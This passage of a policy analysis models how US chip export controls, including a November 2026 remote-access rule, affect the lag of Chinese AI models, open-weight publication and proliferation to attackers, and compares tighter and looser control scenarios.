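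The table shows how many months each group waits, on average, for a capability that a frontier model already has. It assumes that the best Chinese models are 6.5 months behind with the controls, and that the American advantage in training compute would have been 8 to 1 instead of 16 to 1 without them. The 8-to-1 figure is close to the ratio of capital spending by American and Chinese cloud companies. IFP's figures imply that halving the compute ratio shortens the lag by 3.25 months. The table also assumes that if Chinese developers keep their models closed, someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent after 18 months, though this figure is only a guess.

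| Chip controls? | Best Chinese models | Chinese developers | Attacker with no other route | Well-resourced attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Open | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Yes | Closed | 6.5 | 18 | 9.6 |
| No | Open | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.9 |
| No | Closed | 3.25 | 18 | 9.6 |

If Chinese developers would publish their best models with or without the controls, the controls double the wait for an attacker with no other route. If developers would keep those models closed either way, the controls make no difference to that attacker. The controls backfire only if they cause developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed. In the extreme case, where every developer switches from closed to open because of the controls, the wait falls from 18 months to 6.5.

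The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Let p be the chance that a Chinese developer publishes its model when it reaches a given capability, and M the time until somebody elsewhere would publish one. The average wait is then pL + (1 − p)M. The controls increase it as long as

p(controls) × (M − L with controls) < p(none) × (M − L without controls).

With the numbers above, this is 11.5 × p(controls) < 14.75 × p(none), so the controls backfire if they make publication more than 1.28 times as likely. If the chance of publication without them had been 60%, they would have had to raise it above 77% to backfire. If the chance without them had been above 78%, they couldn't have backfired, because that would require a chance above 100%.

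The threshold depends on how soon somebody outside China would have published an equivalent. If that takes 12 months instead of 18, the controls would have to make publication 1.6 times as likely to backfire. If it takes three years, 1.11 times as likely is enough. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for capabilities that only Chinese developers would publish.

The evidence about the developers' motives doesn't settle whether the controls passed this threshold. DeepSeek and others had reasons to publish that had nothing to do with chips, and Alibaba withheld its newest flagship just as it was about to lose access to rented chips. But a developer that is behind gains more from publishing than one that has caught up. If Chinese companies with unlimited chips had caught up and then closed their models, the chance of publication might have been 30% without the controls and 70% with them.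 The average wait would then be 13.6 months without the controls and 10.0 with them, so the controls would have sped up proliferation. If the chance is 70% either way, the controls lengthen the wait from 7.7 months to 10.0.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that selling more chips abroad may increase the use of Chinese models, since many buyers would run open ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned instead that the Biden administration's plan to limit chip exports worldwide might encourage open-source development led by China. The government never enforced that plan, so the warning was never tested. A country with fewer American chips might look for an alternative to American AI, but it would also have less hardware to run Chinese models on.

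Openness matters much less to the aim that Anthropic emphasises. The Chinese government can presumably use the best Chinese models whether or not their developers publish them, so it gets a new capability as soon as those developers have it. In the table, Chinese developers take 6.5 months to reach a new capability with the controls and 3.25 months without them. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, that would keep its future models from terrorists but not from the military, and it would make it harder for American researchers to study what those models can do.

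## What tighter or looser controls would change

In November 2026 the United States made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. If scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient and more open, their models should soon show the effect. So far, most of the news has been about delays. But some of the delay comes from American companies' efforts to block distillation, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

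### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies remote access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Being aware that such access is highly likely counts as knowing, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

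Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 / (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s.

ChinaTalk puts it at about 760. In Nvidia's newer B200 chips it is about 330, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

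A Chinese company could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run with 760 rented H100s. DeepSeek took 54 days with 2,048 H800s, so 760 H100s would take nearly five months if the chips performed equally well. The company could not feasibly repeat Kimi K3's main run. Cunningham estimates that run would take 5,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips about fifty days, so 330 B200s would need more than two years.

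A company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. It might be able to rent smaller clusters at several unconnected sites and use them for experiments or for serving users. The rule also applies when a non-Chinese company trains or provides models for a Chinese one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

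Chips already in foreign data centres are covered too. An operator that starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago. Operators that were already doing so must get one by 17 February 2027, VOA reports. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and has not said what it will consider.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Companies that use the exception must report doing so to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The exception could be very large, because ByteDance is probably the main customer at the two biggest Malaysian sites. It doesn't cover chips used to generate text or video, but BIS would have to check how the chips are being used. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned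 that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

BIS separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

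The rule might not survive a legal challenge, since it departs from BIS's earlier advice on rented computing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one.

### What each account predicts

People who think that scarcity breeds efficiency and openness should expect different results from people who think it mainly holds developers back.

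| What to watch | If scarcity breeds efficiency and openness | If scarcity mainly holds developers back |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given capability | Falls faster than before | Falls at the usual rate or more slowly |
| Time between flagship models | Changes little | Grows |
| Lag behind American models | Stays the same or shrinks | Grows |
| Flagship weights | More developers publish them | No clear change |

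Both could be partly right. Rented chips provide about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training frontier models, so losing all of them would leave two-thirds. In the simple version of Acemoglu's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compute-saving technology would eventually become about 22% better relative to technology that saves researchers' time. Effective compute would then fall by 18% instead of 33%, so greater efficiency would make up for only part of the loss.

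Comparing developers would make the test stronger. If scarcity drives efficiency, Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, should improve their training efficiency faster than DeepSeek, which has used more domestic hardware. But the comparison will be hard to interpret because the companies also differ in funding and in how much they distil.

### The first reports

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. An unnamed source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could push it into early 2027 or later. The delay so far is therefore better evidence of the effect of blocking distillation than of restricting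 chips.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, a pace of one major model every six months. According to a person who knows its operations, the company expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027 instead of January. The same person said capacity inside China couldn't make up for the loss.

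That forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, although the rule applies there too. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports second-hand that Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These on-the-record statements are more reliable than the anonymous ones because listed companies can be penalized for misleading investors. But Tencent's difficulties began before the rule. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled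 a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

The smaller developers are in more danger. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and their other businesses make money. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't have profitable businesses to fall back on, and they need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, calls stalling "an existential risk" for such companies.

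The best evidence for a gain in efficiency is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai claims is as good as much larger models. But Z.ai released it four days after the rule took effect, so the company must have done nearly all the work before the rule existed, and parameter counts don't show how much compute it used. The evidence on openness has a similar timing problem, because Alibaba decided to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max just before the rule took effect. The releases of 2027 will be much more informative about the rule's effects.

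### How many months the rule could cost China

ChinaTalk estimates how long the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute. If they would reach that level in March without the rule and in June with it, the delay is three months. The estimate covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster.

For every additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay grows by a little over a month by the end of 2028. How much it stops depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how many Chinese companies evade it. A simple way to combine these is

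share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share evading).

The table uses made-up percentages to show how much enforcement matters.

| | Strict enforcement | Lax enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute that the rule covers | 95% | 60% |
| Covered compute that BIS licenses | 10% | 40% |
| Remaining compute that evades the rule | 20% | 50% |
| Rented compute stopped | 68% | 18% |
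| Delay in compute by the end of 2028 | About 7 months | About 2 months |

ChinaTalk thinks the remote-access rule covers nearly all visible rentals of frontier compute, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Hidden intermediaries are another problem. In late November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, says middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead. Nvidia said on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track its chips' locations,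 which should make smuggling harder.

A delay in compute causes a smaller delay in capability, because Chinese developers can still distil American models and learn from published research. IFP's figures imply that the Chinese lag grows by 3.25 months each time the American compute advantage doubles. If Chinese developers lost a third of their frontier compute, that advantage would be multiplied by 1.5, adding about 1.9 months to a lag of 6.5 months. The effect could grow, since the rule also prevents future rentals. Before the rule appeared, SemiAnalysis predicted that China's big cloud companies would double their overseas leasing by 2029.

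### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the New York research firm Rhodium Group, compares a looser policy with a tighter one. In the looser scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the tighter one, his administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The table shows how many times more compute the United States has than Chinese companies can use.

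| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Tighter controls give the United States a larger advantage in every column. By 2030, the tighter policy multiplies the advantage by 3.4 if Chinese production grows slowly and by 1.7 if it grows fast. Based on the same IFP figures, China would lag by roughly an extra 5.7 months in the slow case and 2.4 months in the fast case.

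This comparison assumes that Chinese production grows at the same rate under both policies. Critics of the controls think tighter rules would make it grow faster. In the extreme case, where production grows fast under the tighter policy and slowly under the looser one, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 either way. The tighter policy would then increase the American advantage only temporarily, although the increase would be large in 2027.

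Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. It also argues that both policies require the government to first stop chip smuggling and unregulated chip rentals. American cloud companies can't control Chinese access to compute if their customers can get the same chips elsewhere.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

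Chinese developers are already moving to domestic chips. Wu says Alibaba is training the next generation of Qwen on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship models on Huawei's chips.

The bank UBS expects domestic manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share would rise if imports collapsed, even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before, so a high share doesn't mean China will have enough. Rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei already has customers for the chips it makes.

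High-bandwidth memory is one bottleneck. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started to make HBM3, a generation that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Raising that to three-fifths would triple the supply without a new factory, so supply could grow quickly once engineers solve the problem. Processors are another bottleneck. Huawei depends on SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer that has limited capacity, expands slowly and can't make the most advanced chips, largely because it struggles to get the best chipmaking tools.

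American policy is a direct cause of both problems. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 controls on memory and chipmaking equipment as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

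The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" because it will show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Their engineers will also spend time adapting software to Huawei's chips instead of improving their models.

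### The case for selling more chips

According to Rhodium, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American compute. Rhodium notes that he also plays down recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If a Chinese developer builds its software around Nvidia's chips, Washington can later threaten to cut off its supply, and Huawei has one fewer customer.

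In November Huang briefly lost his job during a scandal over chips diverted to China. Rhodium reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, suggested that Nvidia's support for open-source AI was part of the reason, and called Huang's departure a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Even if Sacks is right about the motives, that doesn't show that selling more chips is wise.

Beijing's block on H200 imports weakens the argument about dependence, because the United States can't make China dependent on chips that China refuses to buy. Still, the block suggests that Chinese officials share Huang's view that American chips would take customers from Huawei, so he may be right about the effect of letting them in.

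Another reply is that Huawei is limited by production, not by a lack of customers. If SMIC and CXMT can sell everything they make, stronger demand won't produce more chips next year. It could still increase output over several years by leading investors and the government to pay for more factories. This makes Huang's argument more plausible for 2030 than for 2027.

The two sides also disagree about how much a temporary lead is worth. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that AI could soon build its own successors with little human help, and that whoever builds such AI first may gain a decisive advantage. They add that the United States can slow AI development for safety only if China slows down too. If self-improvement instead brings gradual gains, a larger lead in 2027 is worth less, and lost sales and a stronger Huawei matter more.

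Renting out chips through American cloud companies might preserve more control than selling them. A cloud company can see who its customers are and cut them off, whereas a chip sold to China stays there. The existing conditions for H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) are meant to limit this loss of control by requiring buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. American officials could check this screening much more easily at an American company's data centre than at a Chinese one.

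### What each policy would do to open release

The November rule doesn't restrict Chinese developers from publishing weights or foreign companies from running published Chinese models for their own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of advanced closed models, a control the government had never enforced.

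The rule could nevertheless change which Chinese models are open. It hurts the startups that publish their best models more than it hurts ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, has a stockpile of chips and may benefit from the recommender exception. If Moonshot and Z.ai fall behind, the best Chinese models may increasingly come from companies that don't publish them. But having fewer chips and falling further behind could also give the startups more reason to publish. Investors may push them to release free models to win users, or to sell paid ones to earn money.

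The effect of these changes on proliferation depends on how they alter the average wait for an attacker who has no other way to get a capability. Suppose that stopping all rentals increases the Chinese lag from 6.5 to 8.4 months, and that if Chinese developers did not publish, someone outside China would publish an equivalent model after 18 months. Stopping rentals would then shorten the average wait only if it made Chinese developers more than 1.2 times as likely to publish, for example by raising the chance from 70% to above 84%.

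Selling more chips would have the opposite effects. If it halved the American advantage from 16:1 to 8:1, the lag would fall to 3.25 months. That would speed up proliferation unless the chance of publication fell from 70% to below about 55%. The chance could fall that far if developers with plenty of chips decided to sell their best models rather than publish them, but neither Huang's argument nor Rhodium's looser scenario depends on this happening.

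Neither tighter nor looser controls would affect models that are already public. Most companies that build products on Chinese models don't train their own, so chip controls hardly affect them. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said that even companies that train specialised models don't need very powerful chips.

### American open models and agreed standards

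Washington could also compete with Chinese open models instead of trying to delay them. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Better American open models would give companies and governments an option that doesn't depend on a Chinese developer, and American institutes could test these models before release.

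More American open models wouldn't reduce proliferation, because a criminal can misuse them as easily as Chinese ones. They could even speed it up. If American developers published an equivalent open model after nine months instead of 18, and the chance of a Chinese release at 6.5 months stayed at 70%, the average wait for an attacker who relies on open models would fall from 10.0 months to about 7.3. American developers could avoid speeding up proliferation by publishing only models that are no more dangerous than the best open ones already available. Such models could still win users from Qwen or Kimi if they were cheaper or easier to trust.

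An agreement with China on release standards would address proliferation more directly. It could require developers to test whether a model can build working cyberattacks and, if it can, to withhold its weights until defenders have had time to prepare. Chinese developers already do some of this. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Beijing's October proposal would also let officials license releases of the largest models.

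A six-month hold on dangerous models would help defenders more than stopping all rentals. If defenders need 4.8 months on average and the lag is 6.5 months, the formula used earlier gives them a 74% chance of finishing before an attacker with no other route to the model gets it. Stopping all rentals would raise that chance to about 83%, and a six-month hold would raise it to about 93%.

Those figures assume that everyone complies and that nobody else publishes an equivalent model. The standard would have to be based on tests of what a model can do, because one based on size or training compute would miss small models that distillation has made dangerous. Each government would also need a way to check the other's tests. American inspectors can examine a Chinese model once its weights are public, but by then it is too late to withhold them. They would need access before release, which Chinese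 companies would be reluctant to give to a government that is restricting their chips.
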